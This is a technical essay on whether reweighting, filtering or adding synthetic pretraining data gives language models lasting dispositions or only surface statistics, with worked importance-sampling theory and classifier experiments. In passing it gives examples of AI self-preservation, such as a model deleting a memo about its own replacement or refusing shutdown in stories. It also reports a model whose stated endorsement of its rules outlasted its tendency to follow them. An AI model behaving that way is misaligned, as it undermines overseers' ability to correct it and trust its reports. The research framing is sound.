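# Reweighting pretraining data: lasting dispositions or surface statistics?

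## What is being changed, and what would count as a lasting effect

A large language model learns most of what it knows from a corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words. Reweighting changes how much each source or document in the corpus counts in training. Developers usually do this to make a model better at mathematics, programming or factual questions. Safety researchers have also tried it, along with removing documents and writing new ones, to influence how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users or resists shutdown.

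The results so far are mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a corpus, and their model still chose harmful actions less often after its later training. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of contrary examples later in training could undo a similar effect. Both findings may well be right, but comparing them requires knowing what each training stage does, what the researchers changed, and what would count as a lasting effect.

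### How developers build a language model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then scores the model on the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69; if it gives one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of text to lower the loss. The objective has no term for honesty or helpfulness. The resulting base model continues text, so if it is given the opening of a forum quarrel, it will probably write more of the quarrel.

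The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so their training is unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for the 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters.

| Stage | Amount of training | Peak learning rate |
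|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.0003 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 0.0002 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 0.0002 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 0.00005 |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of answers | 0.00000008 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts, 1,400 steps | 0.000001 |

Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but switches to selected documents, which here include a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. The long-context extension does the same with longer documents. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant.

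Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict tokens, but the text is now example conversations, and the model learns to produce the assistant's side. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and penalises the model for drifting far from a frozen copy of itself. The preferences need not come from people. For the reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a large model and the worse ones from a much smaller model.

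In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. The Olmo team had it write eight answers per prompt, graded them with automatic checkers or another model, and made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. They dropped the penalty that developers often use at this stage to keep a model close to its earlier version. This removed one thing that might make an earlier tendency persist.

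"Survived post-training" can mean quite different things, because post-training recipes differ a good deal. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a stage in which it learned from more than ten specialised teacher models. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, then on human feedback. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one model, Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 trained without supervised fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

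Supervised fine-tuning of the Olmo reasoning model used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. For the plain chat version, it used 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.06% as many as pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is one version of the idea that such short stages can change only the surface. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training merely brings it out.

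Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how much shorter that program becomes when it can use a trained model's parameters. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. They also found that the program may have to be megabytes or gigabytes long to get a base model's best performance, and that post-training reduces that length by several orders of magnitude.

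This is encouraging for anyone who wants to shape a model through its corpus, because the corpus supplies nearly everything that later stages have to work with. But if a few kilobytes can redirect a model towards a task, later training might redirect it just as easily away from whatever the corpus favoured. The tasks in these experiments were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so applying the results to conduct is a guess.

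### Three ways to change a corpus

Imagine a corpus of 1,000 documents of equal length: 600 forum posts, 300 news articles and 100 textbook chapters.

*Reweighting* changes how much the existing documents count in training. Suppose textbook chapters make up 100 of every 1,000 documents, and the developer starts sampling each chapter three times as often. Chapters then make up 300 of every 1,200 documents, so their share rises from 10% to 25%. Statisticians call the ratio of the new share to the old, here 2.5, an importance weight. Multiplying the loss on each chapter by three would have the same effect on average.

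*Filtering* removes documents, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. If the developer deletes 120 abusive forum posts, 880 documents remain, and the textbook share rises to 11.4% although the developer added no textbooks. Even a narrow filter therefore slightly changes the rest of the mixture.

*Synthetic insertion* adds machine-written documents to the corpus. For example, if no document describes an AI system that reports its own mistake to its operator, the developer could generate 20 such stories and add them, so that they make up 2% of the corpus. Reweighting could not do this, because it only changes the weight of documents already in the corpus.

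Developers of real models use all of these at once, mostly to improve capability. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion crawled web documents and removed 84.9% of them with filters for properties such as length, repetition and language. After deduplication, they sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality. In one example they give, the worst 40% of a topic's text gets a weight of zero and the best 5% appears seven times, so a single weighting curve both filters and reweights the text. To set the share of each topic, they trained many small models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture that would make a model best at predicting the correct answers to test questions. This is a sensible way to choose a corpus for capability, but it gives no direct information about conduct.

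Filtering can also act as reweighting when it is applied late in training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model first trained on 10 trillion tokens of a broad corpus. Its developers then filtered the same corpus again at a stricter quality threshold and trained the model on the remaining documents for another trillion tokens, which gave those documents more weight over the whole run.

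Inserting synthetic data is already routine. Sources labelled synthetic supply about 58% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mixture. Most of this is mathematics, code and question answering, though NVIDIA's additions for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* include machine-written reasoning about moral scenarios.

### Telling a disposition from a surface statistic

Suppose a corpus contains many stories in which an AI system refuses to be switched off. A model trained on it will give the word "refuses" a higher probability after "the engineer reached for the switch, but the AI". This is a surface statistic, since the model has learned how often certain words follow others in a certain kind of text. A disposition would affect what the model does outside such stories. For example, while sorting files for a company, the model might find a memo about its own replacement and quietly delete it.

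Lasting dispositions and surface statistics differ only in degree, because both are patterns in a language model's next-token probabilities. A disposition extends further beyond text that resembles the training documents, and it is harder to remove. Both differences can be measured if there is a comparison model that had the same amount of training without the special documents, followed by identical later training.

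**Does the effect appear in situations and formats absent from the inserted text?** Tice and colleagues wrote documents to match one set of test questions and held back another 1,503 questions with no matching documents. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages under a seven-clause charter. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the later fine-tuning examples applied only five. In the largest model, compliance with the two clauses left out of fine-tuning was 53%, against 19% in a comparison model trained without the charter documents. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses with plain descriptions, so some of the apparent generalisation was probably closer to imitation. A change of format is an even harder test, since a model that picks the right option in a two-choice quiz may still act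 differently when it has tools and a long task.

**Does it survive ordinary post-training?** Companies release assistants, and an effect that exists only in the base model will reach few users.

**Does it survive benign fine-tuning?** Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, by someone who isn't trying to change the model's conduct. Customers do this routinely, so a safety property that disappears afterward would be hard to rely on.

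**Does it survive training that pushes the other way?** Enough contrary training will presumably overturn any effect, so the useful measure is how much it takes. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their charter model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was at work. The model then followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's, the figure fell to 13%.

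**Does it hold when acting on it costs more?** A weak preference can decide a choice when the options are otherwise equal. In the same experiments, the crew required by the charter cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew, and the researchers also fixed the premium at different levels. After the ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter about as often at high premiums as at low ones. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, its compliance fell steeply as the premium grew.

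### Durable is not the same as deep

Breadth and durability are separate properties, so it would be a mistake to place these tests on a single scale and assume that the most deeply rooted effects survive the longest.

A habit's survival through post-training is, on its own, weak evidence that it is a disposition. If every recipe in a corpus ends with "serve at once", and post-training consists of mathematics, code and polite conversation, the finished assistant may well keep ending its recipes that way. Later training changes a model mainly where the later data expose an error, and here no example corrects a recipe. The habit could still fade by accident, because parameters are shared, but if it lasts, it affects only recipes.

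The charter model is nearly the opposite case. Its preference extended to conflicts that the fine-tuning examples had never shown, and it held even when acting on it meant giving up more, yet 164 examples were enough to overturn it. In ordinary conversation, the altered model still described the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so its knowledge of the rules and its stated approval of them lasted longer than its tendency to act on them. An evaluator who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

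### The persistence ratio

A single number helps in comparing experiments, as long as nobody leans on it too hard. Let U be the rate of some behaviour in the untreated model and T the rate in the treated one, with 0 marking the measurement before later training and 1 the measurement after it:

persistence ratio = (U₁ − T₁) / (U₀ − T₀)

In an invented example, the untreated model picks the harmful option 40% of the time before post-training and the treated model picks it 10% of the time, a gap of 30 points. After post-training, the rates are 20% and 8%, a gap of 12 points. The ratio of the later gap to the earlier one is 12/30, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the whole gap remains, 0 means it is gone, and a negative ratio means it has reversed.

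The treated model improved during post-training, with its rate falling from 10% to 8%. The ratio is 0.4 because the untreated model improved more, which narrowed the gap. This is a reason to report the four raw rates alongside the ratio. The ratio is also imprecise when the starting gap is small. If both gaps are 3 points, give or take 2, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.

The worst distortion comes from changing the test between the two measurements. This happens easily, because a base model continues documents while an assistant is built for conversation, often with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message). Suppose the invented base models, at 40% and 10%, get no further training, and adding a prompt with instructions to behave harmlessly changes their rates to 25% and 9%. The gap is now 16 points and the ratio 0.53, so nearly half of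 the effect appears to have vanished even though the models are unchanged.

Published figures can lead to this mistake. Tice and colleagues report harmful choices at 45% and 9% in their base models, then 34% and 9% after post-training, when tested with a system prompt that asks for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Dividing the second gap by the first gives 0.69, but that number combines the effects of the post-training and the prompt. Running both prompts at both stages would separate them. If that is impossible, the gap after post-training is still useful for comparing the two finished models under the same test.

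## What importance sampling and covariate-shift theory can and cannot guarantee

Importance sampling estimates an average over one population from a sample of another. Statisticians have used it since the early 1950s, and it supplies most of the theory behind reweighting a corpus. Developers can use it to answer some practical questions exactly, such as how much precision they lose by weighting 1% of the text to count as half. They can learn much less from it about lasting dispositions, because its guarantees concern average loss on a target distribution chosen in advance.

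### Why the weighted loss is unbiased

Let Q be the distribution of documents in the corpus and P the distribution the developer would like to train on. Let L(x) be the model's loss on document x. The developer wants the average of L under P but only has samples from Q. Multiplying each loss by the importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), solves the problem:

average of w(x)L(x) under Q = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × L(x) = Σ P(x)L(x) = average of L(x) under P

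The sums run over all possible documents, and Q(x) cancels, so the weighted loss is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples.

Suppose one source supplies 1% of a corpus and the developer wants it to count for 50%. Its documents get a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and all other documents get 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. If the model's loss is 4 on that source and 2 on everything else, its loss on an even mixture is 3. The weighted average loss on the original corpus is also 3, since (0.01 × 50 × 4) + (0.99 × 0.505 × 2) is about 2 + 1. Without weights, the average would be 2.02.

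*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for prediction, where each example has an input x and an output y. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that inputs have different frequencies under P and Q but the probability of each output given the input is the same. Those equal probabilities cancel, leaving a weight that depends only on the input. For a language model, the input is the text so far and the output is the next token. Reweighting sources often violates the assumption, because the text so far may not reveal its source.

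### What the weights cost in precision

An estimate can be wrong in nearly every sample even if it is right on average. In the example above, the true value is 3. A random sample of 50 documents has a 61% chance of containing nothing from the rare source, in which case the weighted loss is about 1.0. If the sample contains one such document, the weighted loss is 5.0.

The usual summary of this problem is the effective sample size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the standard approximation, N/(1 + variance of the weights), to a 1992 technical report. The weights average 1, so the denominator equals the mean squared weight. Here that is 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505², or about 25.25, so the effective sample size is about 4% of the sample. If a developer raises a source's share from s to one half, the fraction is 4s(1 − s).

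| Original share of the source | Weight on its documents | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.78 | 36% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 | 25.25 | 4% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 250.25 | 0.4% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 2,500.25 | 0.04% | 5,000 |

The last column assumes that the developer trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains and raises the source's share by sampling it more often. In a run of 500 billion tokens, a source with a 50% share supplies 250 billion. If the corpus holds only 5 billion tokens from that source, training repeats each one about 50 times and uses only about half of the other tokens. The whole weighted corpus then estimates an average loss about as precisely as roughly 20 billion fresh tokens in the target proportions would.

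This is only a rule of thumb, and Elvira and colleagues are quite critical of it. The true effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose a quantity has the same average in both parts of the corpus. If it varies only within the rare source, the effective sample size is 2% of the nominal size. If it varies only within the remaining text, the figure is 198%, because the corpus has more of that text than the target requires.

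The approximation also depends on the weights alone, so N equally weighted copies of one document score as high as N distinct documents. A developer who has already repeated the rare source 50 times could give every token in the run equal weight, apply the formula and get 500 billion, even though the rare source contains only 5 billion distinct tokens.

Learning theory turns the mean squared weight into an error bound. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, considered losses between 0 and 1 and m independent training examples. For a model fixed in advance, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

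loss on target ≤ weighted loss on sample + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2 d₂ ln(1/δ)/m)

Here M is the largest weight and d₂ is the mean squared weight. If the learner picks the best of several candidate models, the bound adds the logarithm of their number to ln(1/δ). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.133 with the example's weights and 0.025 with no weighting. A language model's loss has no upper limit and its tokens aren't independent, so this comparison shows the scale of the penalty but can't serve as an error bar for a real training run.

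Cortes and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions, there is a fixed positive chance that the weighted loss of some candidate model is wrong by at least √((d₂ − 1)/4m). A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on d₂, the mean squared weight.

The largest weight matters less than the mean squared weight. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two bell curves with the same width and centres 0.05 apart. They are almost indistinguishable, yet the ratio between them grows without limit in one tail. The mean squared weight is only about 1.0025, and Cortes and colleagues obtained a bound for such cases that requires only the mean squared weight to be finite. But if the target's bell curve is ten times as wide as the sample's, a few extreme points get weights so large that they largely determine which model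 the learner picks.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that roughly exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient when ln w(x) stays close to D, its average over the target distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Calculations based on variance often give a much larger number. For example, if the samples are sequences of 100 fair coin flips and the target is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, their result requires about 10¹⁶ sequences, while the variance formula requires about 3 × 10²¹.

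Both numbers are too large to be practical, and the same problem arises with text. Each flip adds to the divergence, so the required sample grows exponentially with the number of independent features that the weights must change. Making one source more common requires a much smaller sample. Reweighting ordinary text until every document is unusual in a hundred separate ways would be impossible in practice.

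For the source with a 1% share, the same formula gives about five documents, which is too few. The logarithm of the weight takes two widely separated values here, so the condition that it stay close to its average fails. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that covers this case: the weight of a typical draw from the target must become negligible relative to the sample size. Half the draws from the even mixture have a weight of 50, so the sample has to be much larger than 50 documents.

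Developers can recover precision by accepting some bias. One method that Kimura and Hino describe raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the example, taking square roots increases the effective sample size from 4% to 60% but cuts the rare source's share of the training loss from 50% to 9%. Capping the largest weights is another common remedy, though it worsened performance when Cortes and colleagues tried it on a small artificial task.

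### No weight can supply missing text

All of these results require the corpus to give positive probability to everything that has positive probability under the target. This is the support condition, or absolute continuity. If P(x) is positive and Q(x) is zero, the weight P(x)/Q(x) is undefined. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens as this condition starts to fail, and relates the growing number of samples needed to the mean squared weight. The table above shows the same pattern, with the number of samples rising about tenfold each time the source becomes ten times rarer.

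Suppose again that a corpus has no account of an AI system reporting its own mistake, but does have stories about AI systems and incident reports by human engineers. A developer can make both more common, and a network trained on them might well combine the two ideas. That would result from how networks generalise, which the weighting theorems do not cover.

Filtering meets the condition as long as the developer wants a target that excludes the deleted text. But reweighting the remaining documents later cannot restore that text.

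### When weighting changes what a model learns

So far the model has been fixed, and the weights have changed only the estimate of its loss. Training also determines the model, and the theory's result for this case is less intuitive.

Suppose the next word is "yes" 90% of the time in a rare context that makes up 1% of the data, and 10% of the time in all other contexts. A crude model that uses the same probability of "yes" in every context will estimate 10.8% if fitted without weights, and 50% if the rare context is weighted to count for half the data. The weights matter a lot here because a single number has to fit every context. Given enough data, a model with a separate probability for each context learns 90% and 10% with or without the weights.

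Now suppose "yes" has a probability of 30% everywhere. The single-number model can represent this exactly, so it converges to 30% with or without weights. The weighted fit converges more slowly because it is only as precise as an unweighted fit to about 4% of the data.

A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs, and misspecified otherwise. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) proved that, for large samples, weighting examples by P(x)/Q(x) is optimal for a misspecified model and weighting them equally is optimal for a well-specified one. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between the two.

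Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended this to finite samples in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They showed that, for a broad class of well-specified models, no method can beat ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. Weighted fitting is optimal in some misspecified cases, but they argue that modern models are approximately well specified because of their many parameters.

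If they are right, reweighting should change surprisingly little in a large language model wherever the context makes clear what kind of text it is reading. However, this depends heavily on how close the approximation is. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili et al., 2023) points out that misspecification occurs in practice even in nonparametric models, which are much more flexible than models with a fixed set of parameters. A finite network still has to share parameters between contexts, so it may have to compromise somewhat like the single-number model.

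### What an ideal predictor of a mixture learns

Even a perfect model responds to reweighting when it can't tell which source it is reading. Suppose source i makes up a share a_i of the corpus, produces the opening text x with probability p_i(x), and continues it with y with probability p_i(y|x). The probability of seeing x followed by y is the sum over sources of a_i p_i(x) p_i(y|x). The probability of seeing x at all is the sum of a_i p_i(x). Dividing the first sum by the second gives the prediction that minimises the average loss:

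p(y|x) = Σ a_i p_i(x) p_i(y|x) / Σ a_i p_i(x)

This is an average of the sources' predictions, each weighted by the probability that x came from that source. Changing the shares a_i changes those probabilities but does not change any p_i(y|x).

Imagine a corpus whose stories about AI are 20% cooperative and 80% hostile. The odds that a given opening comes from a cooperative story are the ratio of the two shares multiplied by the evidence in the opening:

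odds of cooperative source = (a_coop / a_host) × (p_coop(x) / p_host(x))

Cooperative stories start at odds of 1 to 4, or a fifth of the total. If a developer doubles those odds to 1 to 2, their share rises to a third. The effect depends heavily on the prompt.

| Opening text | Probability of cooperative source before | After doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the hostile source 100 to 1 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
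| Equally likely in both | 20% | 33% |
| Favours the cooperative source 100 to 1 | 96% | 98% |

Suppose the AI character obeys a shutdown order in 90% of cooperative stories and 5% of hostile ones. Reweighting raises the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to obedience from 22% to 33% after an ambiguous opening, but only from 87% to 88% after an opening that favours the cooperative source 100 to 1.

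If a sentence is twice as likely in a cooperative story as in a hostile one, adding it to the prompt raises the odds that the story is cooperative by exactly as much as doubling the ratio of cooperative to hostile stories in the corpus. Several sentences that are more likely in hostile stories will outweigh that change. A user who writes a convincing opening to a hostile story will still get a hostile continuation, because the model has learned how such stories go just as well as before.

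By the standard of the previous section, this is a surface statistic, but it can still have large effects in tests. In Tice and colleagues' base models, harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%, about an eightfold drop in the odds. If hostile text always led to the harmful choice and cooperative text never did, an eightfold change in the ratio of hostile to cooperative text could produce the whole drop on an ambiguous prompt. Their experiment may have changed more than this ratio, but the size of the drop doesn't show whether it did.

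The case for reweighting is strongest when the context gives little evidence about which source it came from, because the prediction then depends mostly on the proportions in the corpus. A new kind of task for an AI agent might be such a case. But if no source could have produced the prompt, every p_i(x) is zero and the formula leaves the ideal predictor undefined, even though such prompts would reveal a disposition.

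### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

Real networks use the same parameters to predict many kinds of text, including responses to unfamiliar prompts. Training on more cooperative stories could therefore change how a network continues a hostile story, or how it handles a task that resembles neither kind of story. The mixture formula rules this out for an ideal predictor, but in a real network it is one way that reweighting could have a broader effect than changing frequencies.

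The method of reweighting also matters under gradient descent. Scaling a source's loss and sampling the source more often are equivalent on average, but they produce different individual updates. If a source makes up 1% of the data and each batch has 100 documents, scaling the loss leaves 37% of batches with nothing from the source, while each of the others has at least one document whose weight of 50 strongly affects the update. Sampling the source at 50% spreads its influence fairly evenly across batches.

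Long training can weaken the effect of weights in another way. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed classifiers on separable data, where the model can get every training label right. With an exponential loss, an example that the model classifies correctly by a margin m adds e^(−m) to the loss. Giving it a weight of 50 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 50, or about 3.9. The margins keep growing during training, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. For linear models, Xu and colleagues proved that the weights affect how fast the decision boundary approaches its limit, but not the limit itself. This helps explain why weights stopped mattering in some experiments with deep classifiers.

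The weights do determine the solution on the part of the data that a linear model cannot separate. Short phrases in language resemble this case, because many different tokens can follow the same phrase and no model can predict all of them with certainty. But long passages are nearly unique, and a large network that reads the same ones 50 times may memorise how each continues, which would bring the problem closer to the separable case.

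Sampling a small source many times amounts to adding duplicates to the training set, which can lead a model to reproduce its training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that earlier versions of the image generator sometimes reproduced training images. A search over 50,000 prompts found a few hundred true copies, all of images with many near-duplicates in the training set. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the rest produced no copies in the same search, and human raters slightly preferred it.

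If a developer trained an ideal predictor to convergence on one corpus and then on another, its predictions would depend only on the second corpus wherever that corpus had any text, so the persistence ratio there would be zero. If earlier influence survives in a real network, it is because later training was short, used small updates or did not cover the relevant behaviour. The weighting theorems do not model any of these conditions, so measuring persistence requires experiments.

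### Correcting a filter in DALL·E 2

The examples above assume the weights are known, which is reasonable when every document has a source label. Without labels, the weights have to be estimated, which Shalizi notes is as hard as estimating a probability density. OpenAI faced this problem in 2022, when it filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images.

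OpenAI set its filters to catch nearly all the unwanted images, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, because it reasoned that further training can teach a model new things later, while removing what it has learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. To test them, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, whereas the unfiltered model had produced men more often than women.

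OpenAI measured the distortion using captions, in which filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter might be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later named the same two possible causes.

To undo the shift, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each. The weight for an image was then:

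weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

With equal numbers of images from each dataset, the importance weight is, by Bayes' rule, the ratio of the classifier's probabilities for the unfiltered and filtered sets. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, its system for matching images with text. If a filter deletes 5% of the images, every remaining image becomes slightly more common and gets the same exact weight, 0.95. Equal weights correct nothing, and the deleted images fail the support condition. A weaker classifier picks up broad categories instead. In OpenAI's illustration, a collection is split evenly between dog and cat photos, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, leaving twice as many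 cats as dogs. Doubling the loss on every remaining dog photo restores the balance between the categories but does not recover the deleted photos.

The weights worked well by the measure OpenAI chose. The frequency reductions of 14% and 6% became 1% and −1% (a slight increase), so the gap between the two words shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. OpenAI calculated these figures by counting each caption according to its image's weight, so they describe the reweighted dataset, not generated images. The company also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples it had already collected, but it gave no figures. OpenAI's target was the unfiltered dataset, so even a perfect correction would have left a model that drew more men than women when asked for a chief executive.

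## Classifiers in which the weights stopped mattering

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers often give one category more weight because it is rare in the training data or because mistakes on it are especially harmful, and they expect the trained model to choose that category more often. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that weighting has this effect early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues, even with the weights still in place.

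### What Byrd and Lipton measured

Their main experiment used 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For each of 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, they trained a network with five convolutional layers, which are common in image models, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They counted how often each network answered "dog" on test photos, on photos from the other eight CIFAR-10 categories, and on random noise.

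Early in training, the weights strongly affected these counts. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to the share of "dog" answers. Networks trained with different weights also tended to give individual photos the same labels. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test photo, while networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is slightly inflated by comparison, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting, which removes some of the noise. Still, changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands seems to have affected the labels about as little as changing the random seed.

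The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Under the more extreme weights, its answers took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so an ordinary run would have ended while the weights still affected its answers.

The weights may have had little effect because each photo has only one correct label, which leaves no conflict for them to settle. To test this, the researchers flipped the labels on 5% of the training photos in each category. The network could still fit the whole training set, wrong labels included, and the weights still had little effect.

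Several common training choices changed the result:

| Choice | What happened to the effect of the weights |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | It remained, because fading began long after the network had fitted every training example |
| L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters | Part of it came back |
| Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers | In a residual network, it was still present after 1,000 epochs, but vanished without the normalisation |
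| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | It faded as before |
| Removing examples of one category | The network's answers shifted clearly towards the other category, and weighting the loss did not correct this |

The L2 result complicates choosing weights on principle, because the strength of their effect depends on a penalty that developers usually set for other reasons. The batch normalisation result is harder to explain. Batch normalisation limits the size of most layers' parameters, but the final layer's parameters still grew large, and Byrd and Lipton did not identify the mechanism.

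### The maximum-margin explanation

A theorem about linear classifiers probably explains the fading. In two dimensions, such a classifier gives the point (x, y) a score of ax + by and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. An example's margin is its score if its label is positive, and minus its score if its label is negative, so a correct answer has a positive margin. For a large margin m, the usual logistic loss is close to e^(−m).

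*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset whose four most important points make a convenient example. Two are positive, A = (0.5, 1.5) and B = (1.5, 0.5), and the other two, −A and −B, are negative. Many lines through the origin separate the positives from the negatives. Once the classifier has found one, it can always reduce its loss by making its parameters a and b larger, so training keeps increasing them. As they grow, e^(−m) shrinks fastest for examples far from the boundary, and the nearest examples soon supply almost all of the gradient. That gradient turns the boundary until it is as far as possible from the nearest examples, which makes it the maximum-margin separator. In this example, the separator's parameters point in the direction (1, 1), midway between A and B.

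Now give A and its mirror image a weight of 50. The first step of training tilts the parameters 25.7° from the midway direction, towards A. As A's margin grows, its gradient shrinks, until A's margin exceeds B's by ln 50, or about 3.9. The two then pull equally hard. That gap stays fixed while both margins keep growing, so the tilt slowly disappears. With an exponential loss and very small steps, it goes like this:

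| Average unweighted loss | Tilt caused by the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 (first step) | 25.7° |
| 0.01 | 23.3° |
| 0.0001 | 18.3° |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11.1° |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.9° |

The classifier labels all four training points correctly from the first step, so the weights change its answers only on new points that fall between the tilted boundary and the final one.

Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the parameters equal the maximum-margin solution multiplied by log t, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights affect only the remainder. The loss falls as 1/t, but the direction approaches its limit only as 1/log t, so halving the remaining angle requires roughly squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also describes late training as growth in the size of the parameters with a slow turn towards the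 separator. According to *Position* (2026), researchers have also seen margins keep growing in deep networks trained on small images.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* by Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) gives a simpler explanation of why the weights drop out. Giving an example a weight of 50 is equivalent to including 50 copies of it. The copies all lie at the same point, so adding them doesn't move the widest gap between the categories.

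Deleting an example can change the final classifier even when reducing its weight does not. If B and its mirror image had a weight of 1/256, the parameters would still end up pointing midway between A and B. If a developer removed those two examples, the parameters would point straight at A, a permanent tilt of 26.6°. So in this setting, filtering is not just an extreme form of reweighting, although it does give documents a weight of zero. This fits the lasting effect that Byrd and Lipton saw when they removed examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) likewise found that removing examples from the majority group reduced errors on minority groups in very large models, where giving the minority more weight failed. But a deletion moves the maximum-margin boundary only if it removes some of the nearest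 examples, and moves it little if similar ones remain.

### Theorems for other weights and other models

Xu and colleagues put a number on how much the weights affect the speed of convergence. For a linear classifier and n examples, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t)

Here γ is the largest achievable margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Extra weight on hard examples can therefore speed up training without changing the final classifier. The theorem requires every weight to lie between 1/M and M, so no weight can be zero.

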